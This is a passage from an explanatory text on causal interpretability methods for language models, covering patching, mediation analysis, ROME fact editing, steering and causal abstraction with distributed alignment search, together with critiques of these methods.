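Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they disabled all three Name Movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying, and Wang and colleagues named the eight with the largest effect Backup Name Movers. They suspect this takeover is caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favours networks that can work without them. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues found that disabling a whole layer can also lead later layers to compensate, which they called the Hydra effect.

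In causal terms, disabling the Name Movers has two effects. It lowers the logit difference directly, and it raises the difference by making the backup heads more active. The two nearly cancel, like the contraceptive pill's two effects on thrombosis. We can change the toy network to show this by letting B respond to A:

- A := X
- B := X and not A
- Y := A or B

When X is 1, A alone produces Y and B is 0. If we disable A, B becomes 1 and Y doesn't change, but if we also hold B at 0, Y falls to 0. Path patching likewise held the other heads at their original values while measuring direct effects, which is why it found the Name Movers.

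Mueller relates these cases to an old problem in philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit it together, either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, her throw is the cause, but the bottle would still have broken without it. The backup heads resemble the second case. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown the first case in a large language model, where the effects of several components usually add up, so each remains detectable.

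He also warns that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a head can affect a later head that affects the output, yet have no overall effect on the output. A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will miss the first head.

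Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a component that helps continue number sequences but none of the earlier components that affect it. When he measured effects on that component instead of on the output, he found earlier components that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. He recommends including only some of these local causes, because including all of them would again make the graph too large to read.

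### Patching in both directions

Suppose we start from the run where X is 0 and copy in one activation from the run where X is 1. Researchers call this denoising, and they call copying in the opposite direction noising. The table shows what happens to Y if A and B both copy X and Y combines them in one of three ways.

| | Y := A or B | Y := A and B | Y := A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising: X is 1, set A to 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
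| Noising: X is 1, set A and B to 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Denoising: X is 0, set A to 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Noising A alone misses its effect when either A or B is enough to produce the output, and denoising A alone misses it when both are necessary. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore use both noising and denoising. They label an arrow OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising does, and ADDER if both do. They added this step to ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning, and tested the results on GPT-2 small.

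For the name task, the OR arrows into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, which fits the idea of backups. The AND arrows typically came from heads with different functions. The combined method was also more consistent than noising alone. When Chen and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning with different random seeds, keeping 1,000 arrows each time, pairs of circuits from noising alone differed by about 90 more arrows on average than pairs from the combined method. Removing the circuits found by the combined method also reduced the model's performance more, so they had captured more of the mechanism.

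The labels are approximations, since heads output vectors instead of zeros and ones. They also depend on how many arrows one keeps in each direction. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, some ADDER arrows will look like AND arrows. Chen and colleagues admit that their circuits are no more faithful than those from noising alone, which makes the practical benefit hard to demonstrate. But better information about redundancy helps someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because disabling only one of two OR arrows leaves the behaviour intact.

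### Testing heads in groups

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) deals with backups by patching sets of heads together and holding some later heads, called witnesses, at their original values. These witnesses play the same role as B when we hold it at 0. In GPT-2's name circuit, ordinary patching gives the Name Movers as a group an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups appear to be the main cause. Averaging over different choices of witnesses raises the Name Movers' effect to 1.16 and lowers the backups' to 0.60.

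A large model has too many sets of heads and witnesses to test them all, so the JuntaLearner algorithm draws sets at random, patches each set as a group, and gradually makes heads from the more effective sets more likely to be drawn again. It starts with large sets, which can contain a head together with its backups, then shrinks them to separate the heads that matter from the rest.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in three models, the largest of which, Llama-3.1-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. One score measures how much performance on a task drops when they patch a small circuit, as a fraction of the drop from patching every head. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one setting per model and 0.67 with the best setting for each task. Patching heads one at a time scored 0.64, and the gradient-based methods scored less. The improvement in accuracy is therefore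 small, and part of the 0.67 comes from choosing the best of many settings. The gain in speed is clearer for the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head separately.

Witnesses were also less useful in the search than the name circuit suggests. Holding all eligible later heads fixed during training lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. In the third model, Qwen3-1.7B, doing so helped find heads specific to one task, but removing the resulting circuits hurt performance on that task less. One likely reason is that the search already measures the joint effect of a head and its backup when a set contains both, so witnesses add little.

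The experiments also measured how disabling one task's circuit affected the other tasks. Some methods found heads whose removal damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the one under study. These heads do cause the behaviour, but only because many behaviours depend on them. Someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 from completing a name would do better to disable a circuit that has a slightly weaker effect on the name task but leaves the model's other abilities intact.

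## Facts and gender bias in language models: locating a cause and changing behaviour

When a language model gets a fact wrong or treats nurses as women by default, one way to correct it without retraining the whole model is to find the component that causes the behaviour and change it. This method assumes that the component with the largest effect on the behaviour is also the best one to change. Researchers relied on this assumption for several years before testing it fact by fact.

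### Direct and indirect effects

To measure how much of an effect passes through a component, we need to separate direct from indirect effects. In the linear model of the contraceptive pill, pregnancy was a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. The pill's direct effect on thrombosis and its indirect effect through pregnancy added up to a total effect of zero. Direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in a linear model, but neural networks aren't linear.

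James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed more general definitions in 1992, and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) expressed them using structural causal models. In his example, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may also affect their recovery.

- The total effect is the change in recovery if we give everyone the drug and let them take aspirin as they like.
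- The natural direct effect is the change if we give everyone the drug but keep each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the change if we withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

(There is also a controlled direct effect, for which we fix the same level of aspirin for everybody.)

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients take aspirin without the drug and 60 per cent with it, and that they recover at these rates:

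| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 30% |
| Drug | 40% | 80% |

If there are no unmeasured common causes, the formulas in Pearl's *The Mediation Formula* (2011) give all three effects, in percentage points:

- total: (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80) − (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30) = 43
- direct: 0.9 × (40 − 20) + 0.1 × (80 − 30) = 23
- indirect: (0.6 − 0.1) × (30 − 20) = 5

The direct and indirect effects add up to only 28. The other 15 points come from an interaction between the drug and aspirin, since the drug helps by 20 points without aspirin but by 50 points with it. The direct effect excludes most of this benefit because it leaves out the extra aspirin, and the indirect effect excludes it because it leaves out the drug. In Pearl's extreme case, a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the drug helps only with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, but its natural direct and indirect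 effects are both zero.

The sum works if we measure the indirect effect in reverse. If patients stay on the drug but go back to their old aspirin habits, recovery falls by (0.6 − 0.1) × (80 − 40) = 20 points, and 23 + 20 = 43. Noising and denoising also measure an attention head's indirect effect in opposite directions, so their results can differ when the head interacts with the rest of the network.

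Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe how much aspirin the same patient would take both with and without the drug. According to *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding*, Robins and Greenland proposed assuming that the treatment's effect on each person is the same at every level of the mediator, which is false in the example above. We don't need this assumption for a neural network, because we can run the network on the same sentence as often as we like.

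### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used these definitions to study gender bias. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit that work with making causal methods popular in research on language models. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then replaced the profession with a word that settles the gender:

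| Start of sentence | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. It averaged 112 for GPT-2 small over 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. It was 0.12 for a copy of the model with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

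To find the indirect effect of a neuron (a single number in the network's activations), the researchers left "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it had when the word was "man", a technique called activation patching. Changing about 4 per cent of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and measured how each head's attention affected the two continuations. Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small together matched the effect of all 144, and the first six the search selected were in two middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the ten can match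 the whole set partly because the search left those heads out.

The neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. But part of the gap may arise because the effects are measured as proportional changes. If two neurons each triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine, which is an effect of 8. Thousands of small effects that add up to 4.0 would compound in this way to about 54, without any neuron changing what another does. For the attention heads, whose combined effects were much smaller, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11 per cent of the joint effect. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results are robust to the choice of measure.

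A more serious problem for anyone who wants to remove the bias is that the total effect doesn't measure only bias. If GPT-2 had no bias about nurses, the first ratio would be 1, but replacing "nurse" with "man" would still raise it to 13.1, a total effect of about 12. The neurons with large indirect effects may therefore carry information about gender in general, which the model also needs to continue a sentence about a man with "he". Vig and colleagues suggest that mediation analysis could show where to intervene against bias, but they didn't test this.

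### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, went on to change the model. They first looked for the activations that let GPT-2 XL, a version with 1.5 billion parameters, complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, needs three runs:

1. Run the model on the sentence and save every activation.
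2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model no longer has a clear subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value. The amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers is that activation's indirect effect.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 of 48 and the last token of the subject, could recover 8.7 of these points. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because everything the model uses for its answer has to reach the last token of the prompt.

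Meng and colleagues next separated the effects of the MLPs and the attention heads. At the last token of the subject, restoring the output of MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. When they held the MLPs at their noisy values while restoring an earlier activation, the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that those layers affect the answer through later MLPs. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the facts to the end of the sentence.

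To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the subject, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before it. The value v is an output that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", while changing its other predictions about the subject as little as possible. ROME then replaces W with

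W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

and C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. If we multiply the new matrix by k, we get Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the subject now retrieves the new value. For any other key k′, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, which is small if the two keys have little in common.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that they wrote for the purpose. Here are the results for GPT-2 XL:

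| | New answer more probable than old | Same, with the prompt reworded | Right answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After it changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in various contexts. The edit did not affect the model's description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, whose field it wrongly gave as astronomy both before and after.

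Human readers found text from the edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models with limited fine-tuning. An edited model also generated false details that fitted the new fact, such as Curie having invented the first vaccine. The edits worked in only one direction, so changing a model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's landmarks. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) finds the same weakness in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, where ROME scored much lower on reversed facts and synonyms than on the edited statement. It concludes that ROME changes an association between particular words rather than what a model knows.

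### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues thought ROME's success confirmed their tracing results, because the edits that generalised best were in the same middle layers. But this comparison averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that people usually edited.

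For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers. They then edited that layer with ROME and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose towards 1. If the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it, the two measurements should rise together. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

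Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and that adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing a particular fact therefore gave them almost no information beyond what they could have learned by editing the same layer every time.

ROME averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, so this may not be a fair test. But tracing also added little on reworded prompts, where the choice of layer left much more variation unexplained. Layer alone explained 27.9 per cent of the variation in success on those prompts, and adding tracing raised this to only 30.3 per cent.

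The result also held when Hase and colleagues varied the experiment. They tried three other editing methods, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a form of localisation that sets activations to zero. They looked separately at the 74 facts that tracing had located in only a few layers. They also changed the aim of the edit, such as to erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped most in an artificial task, where they trained the model to give the right answer even when the subject was noisy, as it is in causal tracing. Even there, it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

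Tracing did help choose the token, since ROME works best at the last token of the subject. But Hase and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this choice fact by fact either. Their study covers only short English statements of fact and two models that are small by current standards.

### Carrying a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer that seems to have nothing to do with the fact because it overrides what the other layers contribute. Suppose five early layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and a later layer adds nothing. Tracing will correctly show that the later layer has no effect on the answer. But if we edit that layer so that it adds 8 to the score for "Paris", the model will say "Paris". Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. Hase and colleagues go further, because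 ROME also worked well outside the middle layers. They did not test their explanation, and they find it surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

If overriding is this easy, a successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact was stored. ROME succeeds at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so we would expect it to succeed at layer 6 whether or not the fact was there. Other studies have also tried to confirm a localisation by changing the component it identified. To test the localisation, they would need to show that the same change works less well elsewhere.

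Tracing and editing also involve different causal interventions. In causal tracing, we run the network with a noisy subject and set an activation to the value that the network computed without the noise. The change lasts for that run only. ROME permanently rewrites the equation that produces the activation, so the MLP responds differently to its inputs in every future sentence. It also makes the MLP produce a value it would not otherwise have produced. We can't infer from the indirect effect of the old value what the new value will do, or which other sentences the new equation will affect.

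The distinction is familiar from medicine. A doctor who measures how much of a drug's benefit passes through aspirin doesn't learn whether another painkiller would work better. To find out, she would have to try the other one.

### Testing edits more strictly

Many later editing methods still relied on tracing results. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests ROME and three successors, which build on the finding that early and middle MLPs recall facts. It applies them to a small transformer trained on artificial facts, editing the first of the model's two MLP layers after confirming that tracing gives that layer the higher score. Choosing the layer by tracing didn't prevent the edits from distorting the model's representations of other subjects and making it worse at recalling and combining facts about them.

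Success rates also depend on how researchers test the edited model. CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that many other tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it answered, so an early mistake couldn't affect later words. When they let edited models answer ordinary questions freely, the success rate was about 39 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods mostly failed.

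### Steering

Steering alters a model's behaviour without changing its weights. To make a model write more positive reviews, for example, we can record its activations on positive and negative sentences, subtract the negative average from the positive one, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations at some layer while the model writes. This intervention shifts a variable instead of fixing its value, and we can switch it off at any time.

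The main weakness of steering is that it is unreliable. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the same steering vector can have very different effects on different prompts. For some behaviours, it had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. An average effect can hide this, just as a drug that helps on average can harm some patients.

Steering also shows that locating a variable doesn't guarantee the best control over it. For example, a direction in a model's activations may be useful for detecting whether a text is positive but not be the best one for making it positive. In early 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared many methods on a benchmark called AxBench. Simple differences between average activations were among the best ways to detect a concept, but asking for the concept in the prompt changed the model's writing more effectively than any of the activation-based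 methods.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, treat localisation and control as separate abilities and train for both. One task is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with four colours labelled X, C, P and A. They look for a small set of directions in the activations that encodes the position of the correct option, so that copying the activations along those directions from a question whose answer is the fourth option makes the model answer "A". They then train the same directions to respond to direct requests, such as "choose the third option", without a second question to copy from. With both kinds of training, the model gave the requested answer for 94.8 per cent of requests held out from training.

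This is better evidence than a successful ROME edit that localisation and control can go together, because the same directions had to serve both purposes on new examples. But each requested answer came from a short list that Muratore and Mathis had specified in advance, and producing one is much easier than controlling the tone of a whole review. The training also rewarded control directly, so the 94.8 per cent can't by itself show that localisation helped. Showing that would require comparing these directions with others at the same layer that had been trained for control alone.

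## Checking a price in Alpaca: does a network carry out a simpler algorithm?

Even a good circuit only lists heads and connections, and researchers still have to work out what they do. In causal abstraction, a researcher instead starts with a simple algorithm that could produce the behaviour, draws it as a causal graph with a few variables, and tests whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does. If the two always agree, the small graph can replace the network's much larger one for any question about those interventions.

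### Swapping a partial sum

A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. We know its answers are right, but not how it gets them. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to their sum.

In this algorithm, the input 1, 3, 5 gives a partial sum of 4 and an output of 9. The input 4, 5, 6 gives a partial sum of 9 and an output of 15. If we process 1, 3, 5 but replace the partial sum with the 9 from the second input, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

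Suppose we think that one hidden neuron in the network holds the partial sum. We can record its activation on 4, 5, 6, copy it into the run on 1, 3, 5, and let the network finish. The output depends on what the neuron really holds:

| What the neuron holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| First number + second | 14 |
| First number + third | 13 |
| Second number + third | 12 |
| Sum of all three | 15 |
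| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

A network could add correctly with any of these arrangements, so we can't tell them apart by checking its sums.

The swap is an interchange intervention, which means running a model on a base input (here 1, 3, 5) while setting some of its variables to the values they take on a source input (4, 5, 6). In a network this is activation patching, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose using the two terms as synonyms. When Wang and colleagues patched a head in GPT-2, they judged the result by how far the logit difference fell. Here we make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives us an exact prediction to compare with the network's answer.

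Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs. A network can give the same output as the algorithm on every input and still have a low interchange intervention accuracy.

### The same result in either order

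The formal condition uses two translations. The map τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

In the addition example, we can either swap the neuron's activation and then translate the network's state, or translate the swap and carry it out in the algorithm. Both should give a partial sum of 9, a third number of 5 and an output of 14.

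Usually each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a group of variables in the network, and the groups don't overlap. Geiger and colleagues show that any such correspondence can be built in three steps: ignore some of the network's variables, merge others into groups, and merge values we want to treat as the same.

They illustrate the steps with a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Two of its three hidden units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, replacing negative results with zero, and the third computes x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three units. For 7 and 3, the units are 4, 0 and 10, so the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues ignore the third unit, merge the first two, and keep only the information about which number is larger. This leaves a simple algorithm that checks which number is larger and outputs that number.

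The algorithm gives the right output for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails their own condition. If the base input is 7 and 3 and the source input is 2 and 9, swapping the merged variable makes the algorithm treat the second number as the larger one and output 3. In the network, the same swap changes the first two units to 0 and 7, and the output is (0 + 7 + 10)/2 = 8.5. The network's output depends on how far apart the numbers are, and the merged variable no longer contains that information.

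### Four ways to check a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, then gave it a price between $0.00 and $9.99. Alpaca made too many mistakes when the two amounts were very close together or very far apart, so they kept them between $2.50 and $7.50 apart. With those gaps, it was right 85 per cent of the time.

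They considered four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary.** One yes-or-no variable records whether the price is above the lower limit. The last step combines it with a check of the upper limit.
- **Left and right boundary.** Two yes-or-no variables record the two checks, and the output is yes if both succeed.
- **Midpoint distance.** A variable holds the midpoint of the bracket. The output is yes if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the bracket's width.
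- **Bracket identity.** A variable holds the whole bracket, and the last step checks whether the price is inside it.

An interchange intervention can distinguish them. Suppose the base is a price of $1.00 with a bracket of $2.00 to $6.00, and the source is $5.00 with a bracket of $3.00 to $8.00. If we swap in the source's value for the left-boundary variable, the algorithm treats $1.00 as above the lower limit, and since $1.00 is also below $6.00, the answer changes to yes. If we swap in the source's midpoint of $5.50 instead, the answer stays no, because the price is $4.50 away and the allowed distance is $2.00. Swapping in the source's bracket also leaves the answer at no, because $1.00 is not between $3.00 and $8.00.

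### Searching for a variable spread over many neurons

To make the swap in Alpaca, Wu and colleagues had to find where the model keeps each variable, and a network may spread one variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Two neurons between them store the inputs in rotated form:

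- y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Neither neuron holds x₁. Suppose the base input is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0. Replacing x₁ should make both inputs 1 and change the output to 1, but if we copy y₁ from the source, the output stays at 0. To get the right result, we have to undo the 20° rotation, replace the first coordinate, and rotate back.

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. For the activation vector at one layer and one token, the procedure is:

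1. Run the network on the base and the source, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace the coordinates that belong to the variable with those from the source.
3. Multiply by R⁻¹ and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust R to make the right output more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

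The new activation is therefore

R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h(base) + m ∘ R h(source)]

where h is the activation vector, m is 1 for the variable's coordinates and 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In the original method, researchers had to choose the number of coordinates for each variable. Wu and colleagues let m take values between 0 and 1 during training, so that they could learn this number along with R, and called the result Boundless DAS. Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so R has about 16.8 million entries. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates.

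### What the search found in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at each token from the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy for each algorithm, and the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
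| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms fit much better than the others. The left-boundary algorithm is the same as the other one except that it doesn't track the upper limit separately, so the two are compatible. Their accuracies can exceed Alpaca's own 85 per cent because a swap sometimes moves the model out of a state that would have led to a mistake. The boundary variables appear around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and the model later copies them to the last token.

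A matrix with 16.8 million adjustable entries might fit its training examples without finding anything real, so the tests in new conditions matter more than the scores in the table. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with the bracket fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, then used it unchanged on a bracket of $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 on the first bracket and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 when they inserted irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In the "True" or "False" test, the alignment also got worse in the top layers at the last token, which suggests that Alpaca combines the result of the check with the wording of the answer only near the end.

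They also tried the method on a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. Accuracy reached 0.69 at some tokens, barely above the 0.66 from always guessing the more common answer, but it fell to zero in every test with changed prompts and on a second random model. The search could even find directions that made the random model output "dog" or "give". These controls are good evidence that the boundary variables in Alpaca came from training. They are also a reason for caution about middling scores, since the two rejected algorithms did little better than the random model.

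Wu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score wouldn't show that an algorithm is the only correct one. A low score wouldn't show that the network lacks structure, because they tested only algorithms they had thought of and only variables that a rotation can separate.

### One theory for many methods

Geiger and colleagues argue that many other methods for explaining networks are causal abstraction with a very small graph. Testing a model's outputs treats the model as Input → Output. The feature-importance method LIME uses the same graph, so in their view it reveals nothing about the structure between input and output. Mediation analysis uses the chain Input → Mediator → Output. If copying the values of a set of neurons from one run to another reproduces the whole effect of changing the input, that chain abstracts the network for those two inputs. Path patching is a series of interchange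 interventions in which the values for one swap come from a run where another swap has already been made.

The theory also allows an abstraction to be approximate. To score one, we choose how to compare the two models' states, how often to use each intervention, and how to summarise the results. Interchange intervention accuracy compares the models' outputs and averages the results. A researcher worried about rare but dangerous failures might report the worst case instead.

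Standard interventions fix whole variables, but DAS fixes one direction in an activation vector and leaves the others alone. Geiger and colleagues compare this with changing one digit of a number. If we set the tens digit of 347 to 9, we get 397. If we also set the units digit, the order of the two changes doesn't matter, and if we set the tens digit twice, only the second change counts. Digits behave like separate variables even though the number is a single variable, and they require the same of features in a network. They don't require features to be directions, and they worry that assuming so could rule out meaningful structure. Much of the later criticism concerns what happens without that assumption.

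### A swap that works by the wrong route

Even a search limited to directions can mislead. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that swapping a subspace can change a network's output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. This can happen even in a network that just outputs its input x. The network has three hidden neurons, with activations x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron isn't connected to the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

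The direction halfway between the first two neurons has perfect interchange intervention accuracy. For example, if the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the activation along this direction adds 2 to each of the two neurons. The activations change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, matching the source. The same happens for any base and source. The swap works because the first neuron tracks the input and the second, which does nothing in ordinary use, can change the output.

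Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in GPT-2's name task and in factual recall. They think it helps explain why ROME can edit facts in layers where causal tracing doesn't find them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a subspace found by DAS is still useful for predicting and controlling a model's behaviour. Both sides can be right, since the false direction is enough to set the toy network's output. Someone who wants to know how the network normally works should also disable the second and third neurons, one at a time. Only disabling the third changes the network's ordinary output.

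### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

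They found 85 different circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each variable. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

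Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers but didn't solve the problem. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

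Graphs in a Markov equivalence class are an older example of several explanations fitting the same data, but an experiment can usually decide between those graphs, whereas the 159 mappings had already passed the experiments. The result for the 85 circuits is less surprising, since a test of completeness would probably exclude many of them. XOR is also an unusually weak test. Apart from some added noise, it has only four inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source, while the price task has an enormous number of pairs. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but say that someone would have to demonstrate this.

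### A map that does the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, make a more general objection. DAS looks for variables with a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map of a layer's activations. They prove that if we allow every such map, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that satisfies five assumptions:

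1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption, though it seems very strong, almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary. The fifth limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network that adds also multiplies.

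The addition example shows roughly why such a map can exist. The hidden activations for 1, 3, 5 differ from those for every other input, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify them and label part of its result "partial sum 4". When we replace that label with "partial sum 9", the map can convert the new combination into an activation that makes the network output 14. This works even if the network never computes a partial sum, because the map itself does the addition.

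Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned. In one task, a small network has to output "true" if two pairs of objects both match or neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. With rotations as the map, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse. With a flexible, reversible neural network as the map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. Whether the variables seem easier to find in the early layers therefore depends on the choice of map. The flexible map also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

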